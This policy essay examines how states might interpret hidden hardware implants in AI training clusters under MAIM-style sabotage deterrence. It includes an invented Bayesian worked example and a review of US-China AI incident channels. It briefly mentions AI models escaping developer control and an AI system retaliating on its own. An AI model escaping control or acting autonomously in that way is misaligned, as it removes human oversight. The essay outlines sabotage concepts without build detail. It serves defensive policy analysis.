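The state that owned the cluster would probably see the implant as a first strike on its AI programme. Wildeford and Delaney observe in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that governments currently regard training AI as normal and firing missiles at data centres as unacceptable. Hendrycks and Khoja expect these norms to change as officials learn what superintelligence could do. They may be right, but a state that enforces the new norm before its rival has accepted it will look like an aggressor. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) similarly argues that MAIM can work only if the main decision-makers already believe in it. One danger it describes is that somebody has not been told about the arrangement, and that person could easily be the official who receives the engineers' report.

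Hardware also poses a timing problem, because an altered component can take months or years to get into place. A state that wants to enforce a limit this way has to tamper with its rival's machines long before the rival breaks the limit. If the rival finds the component before then, it will see preparation for an attack, because it has done nothing to provoke enforcement. Iran would have been in much the same position if it had discovered Nitro Zeus during negotiations.

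MAIM also makes it less reassuring to conclude that an implant was meant for espionage. One reply posted under Wildeford and Delaney's article says that stealing a model's weights is arguably a maiming attack too, because it narrows the gap between the two states. If so, investigators could prove that an implant only copied weights and still not know whether the intruder was spying or enforcing a limit.

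### Criticisms of MAIM

Many critics doubt that states could agree on where the limits are. Wildeford and Delaney note that a nuclear attack is unmistakable, whereas AI improves gradually and no single step clearly justifies a response. MIRI adds that a rival could wait until about the point when AI research is fully automated, but no later, to react. Fully automated AI research may also be hard to avoid, since a model that is generally better at programming will probably be better at AI research too.

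Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections put the time from automated research to superintelligence at months or years. They also think deterrence can work without precise limits. American generals have indicated that they would answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on infrastructure with nuclear weapons, and no rival has tested where that threshold lies. If communication fails, they write, "early escalations themselves act as a message that a line has been crossed".

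The comparison with infrastructure is too favourable, because a blackout is much easier to recognise than the moment when AI research becomes fully automated. The argument about early escalations is weaker still for hidden hardware. Engineers who see a training run go wrong will first suspect a defective chip. Even if they find the implant, they won't learn from it which limit their country has crossed. Hendrycks and Khoja also say that MAIM does not depend on knowing who carried out the sabotage, since the risk of losing a project can deter a state anyway. That is plausible, but a state cannot respect a limit if it doesn't know who set it. Sabotage would probably have to come with a private explanation to work as a message.

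Other critics doubt that sabotage would work well enough to deter anyone. MIRI thinks it would only delay a determined state, because AI hardware is spread across many sites and owners, and operators could cut the power to stop an attack from spreading. MIRI mentions tabletop exercises, which it acknowledges are a limited sample, in which the United States and China commonly sabotaged each other's AI projects in secret and both carried on more slowly. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM is useful even if it does not stop a project, because the rival has to spend resources on protection and reveals its intentions by refusing to back down.

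If real governments behaved like the players in those exercises, finding an implant might become fairly routine. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) argues that in such a world, AI projects would need enough security to keep their technology from terrorists and other non-state groups, but not so much that rival states could no longer watch and sabotage them. The paper rates the risk of war in this world as high.

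RAND researcher Michael Mazarr also worries about war. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, he argues that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other country without using nuclear weapons. He also doubts that intelligence about a rival's progress would be good enough to justify starting a war. He and two colleagues had earlier warned of "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Wildeford and Delaney add that a state may be too afraid of retaliation, possibly nuclear, to attack.

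Mazarr's point about targets applies better to missiles than to implants, because a state that had tampered with a widely used component could reach many sites at once without bombing any of them. Hardware implants would therefore appeal to a state that believed in MAIM and alarm a rival that found one.

Hendrycks and Khoja say that critics blame MAIM for dangers that come from the race to superintelligence itself. *Against racing to AGI* partly agrees, since it expects the risk of escalation to rise in a race too, but it still considers escalation a substantial drawback of deterrence. Leaders who expect sabotage may also see it in ordinary faults, as Acton feared could happen with nuclear command systems.

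### Breaking in to measure progress

To follow MAIM, a state has to know how far its rival has progressed. Jason Ross Arnold explains why this is difficult in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025). Analysts can count chips and data centres, but better algorithms can matter just as much. The Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American policymakers in January 2025 with a model that cost much less to develop than its American competitors. A state can also overestimate its rival. If a country buys chips for a national cloud computing service, its rival might conclude that it is racing to superintelligence.

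States therefore have a strong reason to look inside each other's clusters, which recreates the cybersecurity dilemma. A state might break in only to check that it was not about to fall hopelessly behind, much as the NSA broke into Chinese hackers' computers for defence. But the cluster's owner would have even less reason to believe the motive was defensive, because the test results and training code that show how advanced a project is would also help a competitor catch up. Arnold sees "a fine line between spying to monitor a rival's progress" and stealing secrets to win the race.

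The implant's design might make the innocent explanation a little more believable. A sensor that reported only how much electricity the machines used would give a rival some idea of how much training was going on without handing over the model, but it would reveal very little about how capable the model was. An intruder who wanted to know that would need deeper access, which is harder to distinguish from theft or preparation for sabotage.

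Arnold also describes how fear could lead to an attack. If a state thinks its rival sees it as close to superintelligence, it may expect sabotage and strike first. An implant found then would look like proof that the rival was about to act, even if it had been installed years earlier to count how many chips were running.

MIRI would set the limits much earlier, on the manufacture of advanced chips or the concentration of computing power in data centres. Rivals could monitor these more easily than the abilities of an unfinished model, so they would have less need to break into a cluster. Limits this early would delay some of the benefits of advanced AI.

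### Proposals for a declared American policy

The United States has not said clearly what it would do if another state stole a company's model weights or sabotaged its cluster. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) argues that this ambiguity invites attacks, especially because private companies own most of the systems. The experts consulted for the paper ranked a national deterrence strategy among the top ten priorities in AI security. It would pair a detailed, largely classified policy to guide officials with a shorter, less specific public statement to warn adversaries. Responses could include economic sanctions and diplomatic measures.

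The strategy would also cover cases in which officials are confident about who was responsible but cannot prove it publicly. Gekker and colleagues want independent researchers to start by working out which responses would be proportionate and which legal powers the government already has. Senior officials would then have to agree on a policy, but no office was in charge of producing one. Gekker and colleagues also see a danger in making the public statement too explicit, because a list of strategic AI assets could show adversaries what is valuable and vulnerable.

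Clusters abroad would complicate such a statement. In May 2025 President Trump announced agreements to build advanced AI data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia. Brookings notes that host governments may have legal powers to make companies disclose data or change how they operate. An American company that found unexplained access in a cluster abroad would therefore have to consider whether the host country, rather than a hostile one, was behind it.

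Mazarr proposes a very different declaration. The United States would formally promise not to attack a rival's AI programme to slow its progress, and would try to get the same promise from China. Because he accepts that there is too little trust for promises to be enough, Mazarr also wants the United States to learn as much as possible about Chinese AI, keep investing in its own, and disperse, hide and protect its AI infrastructure. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also recommends making the AI ecosystem more resilient instead of restricting progress.

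Mazarr's plan is still subject to the cybersecurity dilemma. If American spies broke into a Chinese cluster to learn about it, China would have to trust that they were keeping the promise not to attack, and it might well doubt this given the reports of American code in Russia's grid.

The emphasis on protection also conflicts with MAIM, which depends on each side being able to sabotage the other. Hendrycks and Khoja warn against protecting AI projects in ways that a rival could see as a drastic escalation, and they would take it as a sign of hostile intent if a state did so while refusing inspections. On MAIM's logic, a state that removed every implant from its AI cluster and then sealed it off might look as if it were preparing a bid for dominance. This is one of the clearest differences from power grids and other utilities, where removing an intruder and buying better firewalls does not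 lead to accusations of planning a war.

A government could make both Mazarr's promise and the threats that Gekker and colleagues recommend, since it can refrain from attacking others and still punish attacks on itself. But it would have to decide how to treat an implant that had not yet done anything. Gekker and colleagues list weight theft, sabotage of infrastructure, supply-chain attacks and coercion of staff as actions that might call for different responses. An unused implant would count as a supply-chain attack because of how it arrived, even if nobody knew what it was for. If the United States punished every such implant as severely as sabotage, a state that had planted one only to spy would have less reason to refrain from sabotage.

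## A worked example of tampered servers found in a national AI cluster

This case is invented. A country trains models on a national AI cluster of 10,000 servers. A technician replacing a fan notices a tiny component on a server board that does not appear in the manufacturer's drawings. Inspectors open another 400 servers, chosen at random, and find the same component in 11 of them. All 12 servers arrived in one delivery fourteen months earlier. If the sample is typical, a few hundred servers in the cluster have the component.

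### Innocent explanations

A fault is the easiest explanation to rule out, because a failing chip may produce errors but does not add a part to the board. Fraud takes a little longer to rule out. Counterfeiters usually replace expensive parts with cheap ones, and adding a part would raise their costs. But a dealer may have sold repaired boards as new, so the inspectors look for old solder and compare the serial numbers with the factory's records.

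An undocumented feature is harder to exclude. The factory may have added the part to correct a flaw and never updated the drawings. In that case, every board made after a certain date should have it, including boards sold to other customers. The inspectors could ask the manufacturer, but doing so would warn the intruder if one of its employees was involved. They should also ask friendly governments about trackers like the ones US authorities reportedly hid in server shipments.

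Suppose only some boards from this one delivery have the component, the manufacturer can't explain it, and intelligence reports convince the government that a foreign state put it there. A real investigation would also have to consider criminals and disgruntled employees, and might never establish who was responsible. In this example, the only remaining question is what the state wanted.

### Bayes' rule and the first finding

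Bayes' rule is a method for working out how far new evidence should change a belief. It uses priors and likelihoods. A *prior* is how probable an explanation seemed before the evidence arrived, and a *likelihood* is how probable the evidence would be if that explanation were true.

Before the engineers examine the component, officials give espionage a probability of 0.60, preparation 0.25, a signal 0.05 and active sabotage 0.10. These priors are illustrative, since there are no public cases to estimate them from. Espionage starts highest because the cluster holds valuable secrets.

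The engineers then trace the component's connections. It sits on a link between two accelerators and can change the numbers that pass along it, which would corrupt calculations. It takes commands from the server's management controller over a one-way wire, and has no radio or other way to send data out. The engineers also search the server's software, because a simple board can help software steal data, as one did in the DDRop attack.

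A spy would rarely install such a part, so its likelihood under espionage is only 0.02, which allows for the chance that the engineers have missed something. The likelihood is 0.50 under preparation and 0.60 under active sabotage. It is 0.30 under a signal, because a state that wanted to send a warning might have chosen something easier to notice.

The rule is easiest to follow with whole numbers. Imagine 1,000 clusters in which a foreign state has hidden something. According to the priors, 600 of the implants are for espionage, 250 for preparation, 50 for signalling and 100 for active sabotage. Of the 600 espionage implants, 2 per cent, or 12, would look like this one. So would 125 of the preparation implants, 15 of the signals and 60 of those for active sabotage. That makes 212 implants that fit the finding, and 125 of them are for preparation, which is 59 per cent. Espionage has dropped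 from 60 per cent to about 6. As a formula:

P(purpose | finding) = P(finding | purpose) × P(purpose) ÷ P(finding)

The vertical bar means "given", and P(finding) is the overall chance of making the finding, here 212 in 1,000.

### The records

Next, the engineers check whether anyone has triggered the component. The cluster's owner keeps copies of the controllers' logs on a separate machine, and the engineers find no command to trigger it in fourteen months of those logs.

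If the logs were perfect, this would rule out active sabotage, because the component cannot do any damage until someone triggers it. But logs can be incomplete or false, so the officials put the chance of seeing such clean records at 0.10 if the purpose was active sabotage. For each of the other three purposes they use 0.90 rather than 1, because a test after installation or a stray command could still have appeared in the logs.

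They apply the rule again, starting from the results of the first finding. Of the 212 implants, about 143 would also have clean records, and about 113 of those would be for preparation. The probability of preparation is now 0.79, and the probability of active sabotage has fallen from 0.28 to 0.04.

Now suppose that the inspectors find the same component during a military confrontation with the state that placed it. The officials are much more afraid of sabotage, so they start with probabilities of 0.30 for espionage, 0.25 for preparation, 0.05 for a signal and 0.40 for active sabotage. The likelihoods do not change, because the component and the logs are the same.

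| | Espionage | Preparation | Signal | Active sabotage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood of such a component | 0.02 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| Likelihood of clean records | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| **Peacetime**: prior | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| After examining the component | 0.06 | 0.59 | 0.07 | 0.28 |
| After checking the records | 0.08 | 0.79 | 0.09 | 0.04 |
| **Crisis**: prior | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.40 |
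| After examining the component | 0.02 | 0.32 | 0.04 | 0.62 |
| After checking the records | 0.03 | 0.72 | 0.09 | 0.15 |

### Prior suspicion and reliable records

Once officials have findings from both the component and the logs, they reach much the same conclusion in peacetime and in a crisis. The danger comes when they have examined only the component, because in a crisis they would then think that sabotage was probably under way. Polish investigators needed more than three months to work out what had happened at the second heat plant, but leaders in a military confrontation might have only days.

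The officials could also count the same evidence twice. If they raised their prior for sabotage because they heard about a strange part in the servers, and then used the part as evidence, they would become more certain than the facts justify. They could avoid this by writing down their priors before the engineers report.

The second finding depends on the logs being reliable. Suppose the intruder could have altered the copies as well, so that the records would look clean in 60 per cent of cases of active sabotage instead of 10 per cent. The final probability of active sabotage then rises from 0.04 to 0.21 in peacetime, and from 0.15 to 0.52 in the crisis. Storing logs where an intruder cannot reach them is a cheap precaution, and it could determine whether a government believes it is already under attack.

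The low likelihood for espionage, 0.02, depends just as heavily on the engineers' work. If they had examined only the component and not the software, 0.20 might be more reasonable. The final peacetime probabilities would then be 0.45 for espionage and 0.47 for preparation, and the officials would hardly know more about the purpose of the tampering than before.

The calculation also assumes that the two findings are independent given the purpose, meaning that if the officials knew what the intruder wanted, learning how the component worked would not change how likely they thought clean records were. This may be false, because an intruder who can send commands through the management controller may also be able to erase the controller's logs before they are copied. The clean records would then be weaker evidence than 0.10 implies, and multiplying the likelihoods would make active sabotage look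 less likely than it is.

Finally, the four purposes have to be mutually exclusive for the probabilities to add up to one, but a state may have more than one purpose. It might have prepared the component for use in a war and also hoped that its discovery would frighten the victim.

### Choosing a response

The most probable reading does not settle what to do, because some mistakes cost much more than others.

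Quietly removing the component protects the cluster, whatever the component was for. But other owners of the same servers get no warning, and if the intruder was preparing for war, it probably has access elsewhere too. If the component was a signal, the sender may conclude that nobody noticed and try something more visible. If the component had already corrupted any training, removing it would not repair the models, so engineers would also have to test them. Because this component cannot report back, the intruder might not know it was gone and could enter a war counting on a weapon it no longer had.

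The government could also leave the component in place and watch it, as federal officials did with the hackers at Littleton. A command to trigger it might reveal how the intruder reaches the controllers. But if the logs are wrong and sabotage is under way, the damage continues. Suppose a month of watching yields 1 unit of intelligence value if the component is dormant and allows 10 units of damage to training if it is active. Watching is then worthwhile only if the chance of active sabotage is below about 0.09. The final estimate of that chance was 0.04 in peacetime and 0.15 in the crisis, so the officials should keep watching in the first case and remove the component in the second, even though they consider preparation by far the most likely purpose in both. They could reduce the potential damage from watching by moving important training to other machines.

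A private protest lets the other state explain itself or back down without losing face. It also reveals to the intruder what the inspectors have found, which may help it hide its next component better. If the intelligence reports were wrong about which country was responsible, the protest would reveal to an uninvolved state that the cluster was vulnerable.

Public attribution would warn other owners and might bring support from allies. The accusation would be hard to take back and could hurt the manufacturer as badly as the Bloomberg story hurt Supermicro. It would also pressure leaders to punish what might turn out to be spying.

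Retaliation is the most dangerous response to get wrong. In the crisis example, a government that retaliated for sabotage after the first finding would have a 38 per cent chance of punishing an attack that was not happening. After checking the logs, it would put that chance at about 85 per cent. It could still say it was punishing preparation for an attack, but its retaliation might then do the first real damage of the confrontation. There is little evidence about what would follow. Barnett and Scher list as open research questions which methods of sabotaging AI projects would be effective and whether they would prompt further escalation.

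In this invented case, the government should probably move its important training at once, keep several of the altered boards as evidence, and hold off on accusations until it has checked the logs. If the logs are clean, it can remove the rest of the components and protest privately. It would lose little by waiting, unless it had reason to think the intruder was about to trigger the components.

Governments and companies could settle much of this beforehand, including who may question the manufacturer and who preserves the boards. The experts whom Gekker and colleagues consulted ranked plans for responding to AI security incidents as the field's third most cost-effective priority, and better sharing of threat intelligence and incident reports as its second most important. Several of the paper's authors work for security companies, and it discloses that some of its recommendations could bring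 business to two of them. But incident response plans are cheap, and the worked example shows why officials would want them before a crisis.

### Crisis communication between the United States and China

If the government in this example were American and the suspected state were China, or the other way round, officials might want to ask the other side what the component was for. But the two countries had no cyber hotline in 2020, and their 2024 meeting in Geneva produced only ambiguous remarks.

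The two governments have since agreed to create a channel for AI incidents. Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, proposed it to Chinese officials in New York on 20 September 2026. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the proposal left out export controls on chips. Less than a week later, at the end of a summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping in Washington, both governments announced the channel and a regular dialogue on AI. The statements quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) are nearly identical, except that the White House calls the technology "super intelligence".

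The two countries also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their militaries, as Wu (2026) reports in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*. China's one-page statement gave few details. A military channel might be more useful than the AI safety channel if the victim were already considering retaliation.

It is unclear whether a tampered server would count as an AI incident. In September the proposed system was for incidents that could threaten national security, according to ABC News' *Bessent* (2026), and a foreign component in a national AI cluster would surely qualify. But in a speech on 10 November, as summarised in EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026), Bessent described a way for either government to alert the other to a serious incident involving its own models. That description fits a model that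 has escaped its developer's control better than it fits an implant, because a government reporting an implant would be accusing the government it was alerting.

The two governments also have not said publicly who would staff the channel, what they would have to report or what should happen after an alert. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) describes these gaps and cites an article by Christopher LaRoche in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. LaRoche gives the Cold War contacts between Washington and Moscow as a precedent, but warns that without shared criteria, a government could misread a technical event as an attack. Kyle Chan of Brookings suggests starting with limited exchanges of nonsensitive technical information, and expects distrust to be an obstacle.

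Even with a well-run channel, the victim could not simply ask what an implant was for and rely on the answer. A denial would hardly change the probabilities in the worked example, because a spy and a saboteur would both issue one. A specific warning might change them a great deal. Suppose the other state replied by demanding an end to a particular AI project, and this reply was 25 times as likely if the component was a signal as if it was not. In the peacetime example, the probability of a signal would rise from 0.09 to about 0.72. But a state may also invent a warning after its component has been found, as China may have done with Volt Typhoon. If the reply was only five times as likely when the component was a signal, the probability would rise to about 0.34.

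The channel would be more useful for preventing other misunderstandings. A government that shut down part of its cluster to replace servers could explain why, so that a rival that believed in MAIM would not think it was sealing the site to make a bid for dominance. If a rival suffered a serious failure, a government could say it was not responsible and offer information the rival could check. Bessent said the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

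Progress since the September summit has been slow. Caixin's opinion article *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), published on 24 November, still described the next round of the dialogue as scheduled for that month, but by the end of the month there was no public report that it had taken place. When Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on AI safety, while Trump opposed global rules, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

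Bessent said afterwards that the two leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). This could prevent an AI system from retaliating on its own for a suspected implant, but a frightened leader could still act before anyone had checked the logs. In the same interview, he called Chinese AI models "dangerous" and said they were being used in cyberattacks. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. Until their governments decide who will answer the channel and what they can use it for, officials who found a tampered server would probably have to arrange another meeting like the one in Geneva.
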